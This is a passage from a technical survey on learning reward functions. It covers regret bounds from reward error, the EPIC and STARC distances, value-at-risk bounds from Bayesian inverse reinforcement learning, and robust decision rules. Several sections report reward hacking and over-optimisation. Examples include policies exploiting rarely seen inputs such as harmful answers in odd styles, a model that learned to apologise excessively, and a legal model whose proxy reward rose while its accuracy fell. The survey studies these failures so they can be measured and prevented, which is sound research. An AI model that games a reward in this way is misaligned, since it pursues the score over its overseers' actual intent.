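In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) work out which data make a low average error in the reward sufficient for low regret. They rescale regret so that the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has 1, and they measure the error as a share of the true reward's range. Let D be the data distribution, meaning the share of the data that each combination of state and action makes up. For a chosen error ε and regret L, they call D safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a regret below L. A single reward model that breaks this rule makes D unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model.

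Their first result is reassuring. If D gives every combination some probability, then D is safe for any L once ε is small enough. It suffices that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × (smallest probability in D) × L.

The limit on the average error depends on the smallest probability because the whole error may fall on the rarest combination, where an average of ε permits an error of ε divided by that probability. Fluri and colleagues show that this limit is too strict by a factor of √2 at most. For 1,000 equally common combinations and an L of 0.1, the average error must be below about 0.00007. The requirement cannot be met in practice for a language model, because ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 form about 10⁴⁷ possible answers, and the rarest therefore has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷.

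The second result starts with a fixed ε. D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the cases it visits make up less than a share ε of the data. This is because changing the true reward only in those cases, by giving each the highest reward found anywhere, makes the bad policy optimal. The average error still stays below ε, since the changes affect so little of the data.

Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can come in many styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. Such answers hardly occur in the training data, so the reward model can overrate them with almost no increase in its average error. If there are at least 1/ε harmful policies that have no cases in common, no data distribution is safe. With an ε of 0.01 and a hundred harmful styles, for instance, at least one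 style makes up no more than 1 per cent of any dataset.

They also give an exact test for whether a distribution is safe. A distribution is safe exactly when it satisfies a list of linear inequalities, so any mixture of two safe distributions is also safe. Computing the list requires the true reward, the transition probabilities and the policies with high regret, which limits the test to toy problems.

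### What a penalty for change achieves

Developers of language models also penalise moving too far from the initial model. As Liu and colleagues describe, they maximise

(average learned reward) − λ × KL(π, π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy π from the initial one, the reference policy π_ref. The penalty is meant to stop the model from drifting to answers that the reward model scores badly.

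Fluri and colleagues prove similar results for such penalties. If the data cover everything and the reference policy is not already the best under the penalised objective, a small enough error guarantees a policy with less regret than the reference. For any fixed error, however, D is still unsafe if the worst policy's behaviour is rare enough in the data. A separate theorem on learning from comparisons shows that if, for every prompt, the reference model has some sufficiently unlikely bad answer, then comparisons of its own answers are unsafe data, whichever prompts the developers choose.

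The penalty fails because it grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity, while the chance of seeing the answer in the data falls in proportion to that rarity. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(learned reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a bad answer has an original probability of one in a billion, and the reward model scores it 25λ above all the others. Since e²⁵ is about 72 billion, the new policy gives that answer about 99 per cent of the time.

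These theorems concern the worst reward model that fits the data. Fluri and colleagues point out that trained networks often do better than this worst case, and describe their results as only weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

### EPIC and STARC

A better measure of the error might predict regret more closely. The numerical difference between two rewards predicts it badly because it counts harmless changes as error. These include shifts, changes of scale and potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, for any function Φ. For example, a robot might receive a bonus for each metre it moves towards its destination and lose the same amount for each metre it moves away. Along any path the added terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state, so shaping never changes which policy is best.

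*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces EPIC, a distance that stays the same under all three kinds of change. EPIC is computed in two steps.

1. To each reward R(s, a, s′), add the average of γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′), where the states S and S′ and the action A are random draws. Any shaping cancels.
2. Compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps, the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

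They prove that

regret ≤ 16K · ‖R‖ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and K has the same role as κ. It is the most by which either reward's optimal policy exceeds the coverage distribution in how often it takes any step. With K = 1, a reward of size 1, a distance of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 16. If coverage is uniform over a world with 10 states and 4 actions, K can be as high as 400, and the limit becomes useless.

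EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities, so the bound can also cover environments where nobody has tested the reward. In one small grid, two rewards led to the same best route as long as every move succeeded, but the EPIC distance between them was 0.27. Once the agent could slip, one of the rewards favoured a safer route away from a cliff.

The choice of coverage can hide a serious error. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one remote spot that it scores above the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's routes, which never reach that spot, 0.017 on random movements, and 0.397 on a mixture of the two, which reached the spot more often.

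EPIC can also mislead because it measures the error relative to the size of the whole reward, instead of the part that the agent's choices can affect. Suppose two rewards for a robot both give a huge bonus for sunshine, which its route can't change, and disagree about everything else. Their correlation is close to 1, so their EPIC distance is close to 0, but a robot that optimises one may do as badly as possible under the other.

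*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the transition probabilities to remove such terms. In one version, it replaces the reward of each action with its advantage, which is how much better the action is than what some fixed policy does on average in that state. Sunshine then drops out because no action affects it. STARC then divides each adjusted reward by its size and measures the distance d between the results.

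They prove that if the learned reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d

for some constant U. This covers every change that looks like an improvement under the learned reward, so it applies even if training stops early. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant. When d is large, some apparent improvement really does lose a lot of true reward. EPIC has no such lower bound, because some rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment are still a positive EPIC distance apart.

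Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for STARC with the same measure of length, or 0.873 with a better one. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, they had to estimate the distance from samples, and the results were far less exact. The estimated distance was 0.90 instead of 0 for two equivalent rewards, and 1.71 instead of 2 for two opposite ones. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly but were too inaccurate to support a regret bound. The theorems also assume finitely many states and give no value for U.

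Computing either distance requires the true reward, which is available only in benchmarks and calibration tasks. A learner with a confidence set can instead compute the largest distance from its estimate to any reward in the set. This is an upper bound on the distance to the true reward, and it holds with the probability that the set contains the true reward.

### Measures in human–robot interaction

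Researchers who study how robots learn from people tend to use simpler measures. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) divides most of them into two groups. Parameter-based measures compare the learned weights with the true ones, for example by alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between them. Reward-based measures compare the true reward the robot earns on some task with the most it could earn.

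They prove that neither group gives a worst-case guarantee. The loss of true reward has no upper limit even when alignment is arbitrarily close to 1, but not equal to it. A robot that earns nearly all the available reward on a training task can earn almost none on a test task. The first theorem doesn't contradict the bound 2ε/(1 − γ), because a small error in the weights gives a small error in the reward only if the features are limited in size, as the route with twenty close passes showed.

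In a worked example, a vehicle balances the length of its path against jerky turns, and the user gives both equal weight, (0.5, 0.5). Two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), have the same alignment with the user's weights, 0.98. On one task, the first estimate loses 0.08 of reward and the second loses 0.52. On another, the first loses 0.17 and the second loses nothing. Small errors in the weights often have no effect until they make the planner choose a different path, as when the delivery robot's estimate of θ falls below the length of a worthwhile detour.

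Wilde and Alonso-Mora then drew random weights for three simulated tasks and treated them as estimates of one another, without running any learning algorithm. The correlation between alignment and reward averaged only 0.41 to 0.45. The correlation between reward in training and reward in testing averaged 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for a robot arm that served drinks. All the tasks were simple, so it is unclear how well these figures apply to real robots.

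### New agents trained on old rewards

A more direct test is to freeze the learned reward, train an agent on it from scratch and measure the true reward the agent earns. Gleave and colleagues did this in a maze where the agent has to get round a wall. They simulated the feedback from the true reward. For methods that train an agent alongside the reward, the table shows that agent's score. Scores closer to zero are better.

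| Learned from | EPIC distance (mixed coverage) | Original agent | New agent | New agent, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True reward) | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Reward labels | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Demonstrations, reward depends on state | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Demonstrations, reward depends on state and action | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
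| (Mirage) | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The two rewards learned from demonstrations were reasonable along the paths their original agents took, but gave poor guidance to an untrained agent that started elsewhere. The original agents did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, so anyone who looked only at them would have concluded that the learned rewards were good.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues found that rewards learned from comparisons can fail in the same way. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of questions, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. More practice made the original agents better but the new agents worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that skilled agents supply mostly clips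 of good running, so the reward model gets little data on the clumsy movements every new agent starts with. The effect did not appear in their small grid worlds.

One of those worlds has two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents seldom visited the outer room, and some reward models mistakenly gave high scores to squares there. Several new agents went to those squares and earned almost nothing. Every new agent trained on the average of five reward models did at least as well as the original, because the five rarely made the same mistake. McKinney and colleagues warn that what helps in such small experiments may not help in larger ones.

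### Over-optimisation

A policy can get worse as optimisation becomes stronger, even if the reward model stays the same. The simplest kind of optimisation is best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Suppose the true rewards of answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learned reward is exact except for one answer in a thousand, which has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1. The average error is again 0.001.

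| Answers to choose from | Learned reward of the chosen answer | True reward of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

At first, choosing from more answers leads to better ones. Beyond about 30 answers, it mostly leads to ones the reward model overrates, and this change can't be detected from the learned reward.

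Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented this pattern for language models in 2023, using a stronger reward model in place of the true reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they found it with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that it has remained consistent across training methods and model sizes.

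In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. The language model apologised more and more, and training collapsed. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The logged divergence from the starting model was still below 0.01, so a penalty on divergence would have had little effect. On a larger set of 320 questions, training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and 4 wrong answers into right ones. The answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

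Robots that learn from visual reward models have a similar problem. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that a reward model's overall accuracy can hide errors in the cases that optimisation makes more common.

The decline starts sooner in some cases than in others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions that the studies use different tasks, evaluators and measures, so they support a shared mechanism of failure but no single law. Developers therefore cannot use a curve fitted to one reward model to decide when to stop optimizing against another.

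### Asking about what the optimised policy does

A reward model has to be accurate on the behaviour that the optimised policy produces, which nobody knows until optimisation is under way. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers is, in general, the wrong one for the updated policy, even with unlimited data. It proposes refitting the reward model from time to time, giving more weight to old comparisons of answers that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. Reweighting requires no new comparisons from people, but it cannot provide information about kinds of answers that are missing from the old data.

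Only new questions can do that, so the experiments have to continue while the policy is being optimised. Suppose all the robot's questions have been about detours along pavements. Its reward counts only minutes and close passes, so the best policy may cut across front gardens, where there is nobody to pass. The robot could learn that the owner objects from a single question about the garden route, but never from more questions about pavements. The designers could then add a penalty for gardens and optimise again. Asghari and colleagues apply the same principle by continuing to ask about the language model's latest answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that repeated retraining on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

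Questions about the current policy limit the last bracket of the three-part regret formula, Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂), which is the amount by which the learned reward overrates the policy in use. They do not limit the first bracket, J(π*) − Ĵ(π*), which is the amount by which the learned reward underrates the best policy. If the robot wrongly infers that the owner hates the riverside path, it will never take that path, and questions about its own routes will never correct the mistake. The learner therefore also has to ask about policies that it does not use but that would be best under some reward in its confidence set.

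Finding rare faults by checking behaviour at random takes a lot of reviewing. If the policy does something the owner would hate on one trip in a thousand, the owner has to review about 3,000 trips to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Each round of optimisation can introduce new faults, so some of the checking has to come after the last update.

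## Bounding a policy's loss from a posterior over rewards

A regret bound based on the error in the reward includes errors that don't affect any decision. Suppose that on the robot's round, a detour around an adult takes 1 minute and the penalty for passing one is between 2 and 10 minutes. The robot should take the detour wherever the penalty falls in that range. But an estimate of 6 could still be wrong by 4, so a bound based on that error would allow a loss of 4 minutes per adult. A learner with a posterior can avoid this by computing the policy's loss under each plausible reward. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) proposes a practical way to do this.

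### Sampling rewards and sorting losses

The method works for any policy, including one that somebody wrote by hand. It has four steps.

1. Draw N rewards from the posterior, given the person's demonstrations and a noisy-rational human model.
2. For each sampled reward, find the best policy and compute how far the policy under test falls short of it.
3. Sort these N losses from smallest to largest.
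4. Report the loss at a rank high enough to exceed a chosen quantile with a stated confidence.

The quantile is called the value at risk, a term from finance. The 95 per cent value at risk is the loss that the policy has a 5 per cent posterior probability of exceeding. Multiplying a reward by ten multiplies the loss by ten, so Brown and Niekum fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the reward weights to sum to 1.

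The robot measures everything in minutes, which gives its rewards a natural scale. Suppose it refuses the 8-minute detours, and every penalty from 7 to 9 minutes for passing a child is equally likely. For a sampled penalty c, the loss per child is c − 8 when c is above 8 and zero otherwise. The 95th percentile of c is 8.9, so the value at risk is 0.9 minutes per child, and the wide uncertainty about adults does not increase it.

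### How many samples are enough

A finite sample may miss the high losses, so the learner needs a margin for bad luck. Each independent sample has a 95 per cent chance of falling below the 95th percentile. The chance that 59 samples all fall below it is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

The largest of 59 sampled losses is at least as high as the 95th percentile with just over 95 per cent confidence. With 58 samples, the confidence would be just under 95 per cent. Bounding the 99th percentile with 95 per cent confidence would take 299 samples.

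With more samples, the learner can use a loss below the largest. The number of samples under the α-quantile has a binomial distribution, so the learner takes the smallest rank k for which

P(Binomial(N, α) ≤ k − 1) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted chance of a sampling error. For the robot, the largest of 59 losses is typically about 0.97 minutes. With 495 samples the rule selects the 17th-largest loss, typically about 0.93, which is closer to the exact value of 0.9.

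These counts assume independent samples. Learners usually sample the posterior with a Markov chain, which moves from one reward to the next in small random steps. Neighbouring samples are therefore similar, and 59 in a row may all come from one small region of the posterior. If each sample has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, and the correlation halves with each further step, estimating an average equally well takes roughly three times as many samples as it would if they were independent. Brown and Niekum ran each chain for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th after that, which leaves 495. Thinning reduces the correlation but does not guarantee that the remaining samples are independent.

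The result involves two separate probabilities. More computation reduces δ, the risk of a sampling error, but only more evidence about the person can narrow the posterior. The 95 per cent value at risk does not measure how large the losses are in the worst 5 per cent of cases. If the posterior gives a 4 per cent probability to a reward under which the policy loses 1,000 minutes, the value at risk may still be zero. Brown and Niekum point out that the sorted losses can also be used to calculate other measures, such as conditional value at risk, which averages the losses in the worst cases.

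### Comparison with worst-case bounds

Earlier guarantees relied on feature counts, the discounted number of times a policy encounters each feature, such as a type of terrain. When the reward is linear, a policy's return is the sum of its feature counts multiplied by their weights. If the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, a policy's return can fall short of the demonstrator's by at most the largest difference between their counts for any one feature. This limit covers a reward that puts all its weight on that feature, even if the demonstrations make such a reward implausible. The learner must also estimate the demonstrator's counts from a few demonstrations, and a guarantee by Syed and Schapire (2008) adds a margin for the resulting error.

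Brown and Niekum compared the two approaches on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight types of terrain and perfect simulated demonstrators. The table shows how far, on average, the value-at-risk bounds exceeded the true loss, next to Syed and Schapire's bound.

| Demonstrations | 95% value at risk | 99% value at risk | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 63.77 |
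| 9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 47.53 |

No policy in these grids can lose more than 10, so the older bound is uninformative even after nine demonstrations. It would take 23,146 demonstrations to bring it down to 0.94. The 95 per cent limit was at least as high as the true loss in 98 per cent of cases, and the 99 per cent limit in all of them. In other tests, Brown and Niekum's limits were often four times tighter than the plain difference in feature counts, which included no margin for sampling error.

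Feature counts can also rank policies in the wrong order. In a driving simulation, the learner saw one 100-step demonstration in which the driver changed lanes at random but hit nobody. The learner then compared three policies.

| Policy | Collisions | Limit from feature counts | Limit from 95% value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
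| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The bound based on feature counts is worst for the safe policy because that policy spends much more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did. The posterior takes into account what the demonstrator could have done instead. A demonstrator who keeps steering out of the way of other cars probably dislikes collisions, even though collisions are rare under most policies.

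In the grid experiments, Brown and Niekum drew the true rewards from the same uniform distribution that the learner used as its prior, and the demonstrators were as reliable as the learner assumed. The accuracy figures therefore show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but they don't test those assumptions.

### Asking where the risk is largest

A learner can also compute the value at risk separately for each state in which the policy might start. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses these values to choose experiments. The learner finds its most probable reward and the best policy for it, computes that policy's value at risk from every state, and asks the person what to do in the state where it is highest. It then updates the posterior and repeats until the highest value at risk falls below a threshold.

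By contrast, the uncertainty rule of Lopes and colleagues selects the state where the plausible rewards disagree most about the person's action, regardless of how much the disagreement would affect the policy's loss. Brown and colleagues illustrate the difference on a small grid with coloured squares. Both rules selected the same first query, but the uncertainty rule's second query was another state next to a blue square. Every route from that side of the grid crosses blue, so knowing how bad blue is would not change the route. The risk-aware rule's second query was a state next to a yellow square.

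On random 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, the risk-aware rule reduced the policy's loss faster than the uncertainty rule or random questions. On another grid, which had a barrier, random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

The comparison with information gain, in which the simulated person watched the learner's own behaviour and marked the good and bad parts, was less one-sided. A rule that chose behaviour by expected information gain learned more per question, but it took 866 seconds to choose each question, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-aware rule. A person is unlikely to wait 14 minutes for the next question, although faster ways of estimating information gain would shorten the wait.

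Risk-aware queries can ask about the less useful choice, as Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) show in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, the learner makes two choices in a row. One option earns 2 and the other loses 2 in the first choice, while the options earn or lose 10 in the second. The learner doesn't know which option is which in either case. A policy that starts at the first choice can get both wrong, so the value at risk is highest there if the discount factor is above 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9 and both starting points equally likely, the expected regret is 10.5. Asking about the first choice reduces it only to 9.5, while asking about the second reduces it to 1.

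The remedy is to count only the loss from the mistake made in each state, not from later mistakes. Bajgar and colleagues choose the question that reveals most about these immediate losses, and in one version they weight each state by how often the policy visits it. On 10 × 10 grids with only two starting states, the weighted version reached zero regret within 50 questions, ahead of the risk-aware rule. On 8 × 8 grids where every state was an equally likely start, the two did about equally well. They still consider the risk-aware rule a strong option.

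They also prove an upper bound on the number of questions their unweighted rule needs before the posterior probability of a regret above ε is at most δ. This is the first such guarantee for active inverse reinforcement learning from noisy demonstrators, but its constants are enormous. For 100 states, 4 actions, a β of 4, a discount factor of 0.9, and ε and δ both 0.1, the bound is about 1.5 trillion questions. In the experiment on 10 × 10 grids, the weighted version of the rule met the same standard within 50 questions.

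### Deciding when to stop

A limit on the loss can also tell the learner when it has seen enough. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose two stopping rules. The first divides the loss by the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random:

normalised loss = [J(π*) − J(π)] / [J(π*) − J(random policy)].

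A normalized loss of 0 means the policy is optimal and 1 means it is no better than a random policy, so a person can choose a threshold without knowing the units of the reward. The learner stops once its upper bound on the 95 per cent value at risk of this loss is below the threshold.

The second rule is for a person who already has a working policy and wants a better one. The learner computes

improvement = [J(π) − J(baseline)] / J(baseline)

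for each sampled reward and stops when a lower limit on it exceeds a chosen percentage. This formula requires the baseline's return to be positive. The delivery robot's returns are all negative, so replacing a trip worth −6 with one worth −4 would count as an improvement of −33 per cent. Dividing by the absolute value would correct the sign, but the percentage would still change if the designers added a constant to every reward.

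Both rules recompute the limit after each demonstration. Repeated checks make an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval unreliable, but a posterior doesn't need to be corrected for them. If the prior and the human model are right, the posterior's probabilities are correct on average over the people the prior describes, whenever the learner stops. They may still be wrong more often for a particular person, and each check has its own small risk of sampling error.

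Trinh and colleagues tested the rules on a grid, a driving task, a lunar lander and a task with a lava pit. In a preliminary test on 5 × 5 grids, the limit on normalised loss was correct in almost all cases and close to zero after five or six demonstrations. The main tests rated each rule by its F1 score, which is 1 if the learner always stops when its policy is good enough and never stops too early. The normalised-loss rule scored close to 1 on the grid and the driving task at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. A simpler rule, which stopped when the policy had not changed for several demonstrations, scored significantly lower. Another rule, which stopped when the policy matched a set of held-out demonstrations, scored about as well as the normalised-loss rule but needed more demonstrations.

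The improvement rule had F1 scores of 0.95 or higher for thresholds from 20 to 60 per cent. It stopped after demonstrations in about 67 per cent of the states in the grid and driving tasks, and after about six full demonstrations in the other two tasks. Trinh and colleagues report similar numbers for the normalised-loss rule. Letting the learner choose the state with the highest value at risk reduced the number of demonstrations by about 13 per cent under either rule. The older guarantees based on feature counts would require between 1.6 and 3.7 million demonstrations to reach a normalised loss of 0.1 on the grids.

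Eleven people then taught the learner in the grid and driving tasks without knowing which stopping rule was in use. They either received a reward function or designed their own. Afterwards they rated how well the learned policy matched their intent on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Stopping rule | States shown, grid | Rating, grid | States shown, driving | Rating, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised loss below 0.3 | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
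| Policy stops changing | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Policy matches held-out data | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The normalised-loss rule needed significantly fewer demonstrations, but the differences in ratings were not statistically significant. The rule needed over 60 per cent fewer demonstrations with people than in the simulations. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because people chose informative states, whereas the simulated demonstrators chose states at random. Ratings test the limit only indirectly. The researchers had each person's stated reward, so a direct test would be to compute the true loss and count how often it exceeded the limit.

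### When the posterior is wrong

The quantile is computed from the posterior, so it is only as reliable as the prior and the human model. The owner in the earlier example has a true θ of 3, but each minute of delay feels to them like a minute and a half. After 62 answers, the robot's posterior is centred on 2, with a 95th percentile of 2.4. On a street with a 2.5-minute detour, the robot takes the direct route and reports a value at risk of zero, but the true loss is half a minute per trip.

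A bad prior can have the same effect where the person has given no evidence. Suppose the robot could save 1 minute by crossing a front garden, and none of the owner's answers concern gardens. If the prior treats every garden penalty from 0 to 10 minutes as equally likely, the value at risk of taking the shortcut is 8.5 minutes, but if the prior covers only penalties from 0 to 1 minute, the value at risk is zero. We cannot tell from the existing answers which prior is better.

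Brown and Niekum found that the bound failed when the learner assumed demonstrators were too consistent. They simulated demonstrators who acted at random 20 per cent of the time and varied the consistency that the learner assumed. With an assumed consistency above 1 and up to 10, the bound was nearly always correct. At 50, it often fell below the true loss because the learner treated random moves as deliberate choices.

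Trinh and colleagues found that their rule's rate of false stops stayed below 5 per cent until about 20 per cent of the demonstrations were suboptimal. In the user study, 14 per cent of demonstrations were suboptimal on the grid and 8 per cent in the driving task, where people made mistakes even under rewards they had designed themselves. These percentages are reassuring only if human mistakes resemble the simulated ones, because scattered mistakes partly cancel out, whereas a distorted sense of time biases every answer in the same direction.

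### Checks and repairs

Markov chains are slow for large tasks, so researchers approximate the posterior with faster methods that may understate the uncertainty. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on 100 random grids by counting how often their 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward of a state. The intervals contained it 89 per cent of the time for a Markov chain method, 90 per cent for the paper's own faster method, and 52 per cent for an earlier fast method called AVRIL. A value at risk computed from AVRIL's posterior could therefore be far too low.

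Value at risk depends on the tail, which can be inaccurate even when the intervals for single states are good. In the same study, each method also produced a cautious policy designed to do well in the worst 10 per cent of cases under its own posterior. Under the Markov chain's posterior, the new method's policy scored 49.7 in those cases, while the Markov chain's policy scored 62.1. Bajgar and colleagues take this as a sign that their method represents the tail less accurately than it represents the average. The demonstrators followed the noisy-rational model with the consistency that the learner assumed, so the test does not cover human bias.

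Another approach does without the prior. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build a confidence ellipsoid from demonstrations in several environments and prove that, with high probability,

loss in an environment ≤ g × (radius of the ellipsoid)².

Here g is large if the best policy in that environment depends on parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations revealed little about. After a warm-up in which it tries each environment in turn, the learner requests its next demonstration in the environment where its estimate of g is largest. Because the loss includes a bonus for varied behaviour, the best policy changes smoothly with the reward, and a small error in the reward increases the loss only in proportion to the error's square. After n rounds, the bound is therefore roughly proportional to 1/n instead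 of 1/√n. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives, though with a much shorter warm-up than the theorem requires.

The main result of Villin and colleagues assumes a demonstrator who follows the human model exactly, with a known consistency. They extend it to other demonstrators by adding an error term proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour. This term makes the dependence on human bias explicit, but someone still has to supply the size of the shortfall, just as someone has to supply the declared limits in Kim and colleagues' work.

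Trinh and colleagues suggest a calibration stage before teaching begins, to estimate how suboptimal the person is and set β accordingly. This would help with a careless demonstrator but not with the owner's distorted sense of time. Even with β set to 1.5, the value that best fits the owner's answers, the posterior is still centred on 2 and the value at risk is still zero.

The calibration has to measure the distortion itself. Suppose the delivery game has shown that a minute feels like 1.4 to 1.6 minutes to the owner. If the robot includes that range in its human model, the posterior moves to a centre of 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.27. The value at risk then rises from zero to about 0.95 minutes for refusing the 2.5-minute detour and is zero for accepting it, so the robot takes the detour. As before, the correction is right only if the distortion carries over from the game to real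 deliveries and counts as a mistake.

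## Using the bound in control and safety decisions

The delivery game and the owner's answers together put θ between 2.1 and 4.0 minutes. A 5-minute detour is too long for every value in that range, so the robot refuses it. Whether a 2.6-minute detour is worth taking depends on where θ falls in the range, so the robot needs a rule for acting when the plausible rewards lead to different choices.

### Worst case and largest regret

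The most cautious of the common rules picks the policy with the best worst case. If C is the confidence set and J_r(π) is the return of policy π under reward r, the rule is

max over π of [min over r in C of J_r(π)].

A detour of x minutes carries a penalty of exactly x, while the direct route carries a penalty of θ, which could be as high as 4.0. The robot therefore takes every detour shorter than 4.0 minutes. If θ is really 2.1, this wastes up to 1.9 minutes for each close pass it avoids.

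Minimising the largest regret takes both kinds of mistake into account:

min over π of [max over r in C of (max J_r − J_r(π))].

Taking the 2.6-minute detour loses at most 2.6 − 2.1 = 0.5 minutes, and refusing it loses at most 4.0 − 2.6 = 1.4 minutes, so the robot takes it. The robot takes any detour shorter than 3.05 minutes, the midpoint of the interval. With the uncorrected interval of 1.5 to 2.5, it would refuse the 2.6-minute detour under either rule, losing 0.4 minutes each time if θ is 3.

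Choosing at random can reduce the largest expected regret further. If the robot takes the detour with probability p, its expected regret is at most 0.5p or 1.4(1 − p), whichever is larger. Both are about 0.37 when p is about 0.74. But the owner would see the robot treat identical streets differently.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend the regret rule to any use of a learned reward. They object that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set and treat it as the true one, without estimating the loss that could result. Their learner picks the option whose largest loss over the set is smallest, and they call this minimized worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. The robot's data have an uninformativeness of 0 for a 5-minute detour and 0.5 for a 2.6-minute one if the robot does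 not choose at random. For the task of reporting θ itself, the uninformativeness is 0.95, half the width of the interval.

The reward estimate with the smallest worst-case error may be one that the data have ruled out. Suppose the data leave two ranges for θ, from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, as can happen in the small grid that Hong and colleagues describe. That estimate is then 5, which is in neither range. In that grid, moving up from the centre is best for every remaining θ but not for a θ of 5, so a robot that planned with this estimate would choose a move that is wrong for every remaining θ. It is therefore safer for the robot to minimise the loss from its decision than the error in its reward estimate.

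Other methods also reduce the set to one reward. Kim and colleagues pick the reward that most favours the average demonstrator over some policy known to be much worse. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives explicit formulas for an average of all the rewards that fit, and plans with that average. An average is a good choice if its weights reflect how plausible each reward is, but neither method limits the largest loss.

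### Average return and tail risk

A learner with a posterior can maximise the expected return, E[J_r(π)]. This is the same as planning with the mean reward, as *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) does, so the spread of the posterior does not affect the plan. If every θ from 2.1 to 4.0 is equally likely, the robot takes detours shorter than 3.05 minutes, as it would if it knew that θ was 3.05.

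Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the average with the tail. They maximise

λ · E[J_r(π)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR(J_r(π)),

where CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average return in the worst 5 per cent of cases (or another chosen share). The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. For the robot, the worst 5 per cent of values for θ average 3.95. With λ at 0.5, the direct route counts as costing halfway between 3.05 and 3.95, so the robot takes detours shorter than 3.5 minutes.

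Finding the policy with the best value at risk is computationally intractable in general, but CVaR is much easier to optimise because of an identity:

CVaR = max over σ of [σ − E[max(0, σ − J_r(π))] / 0.05].

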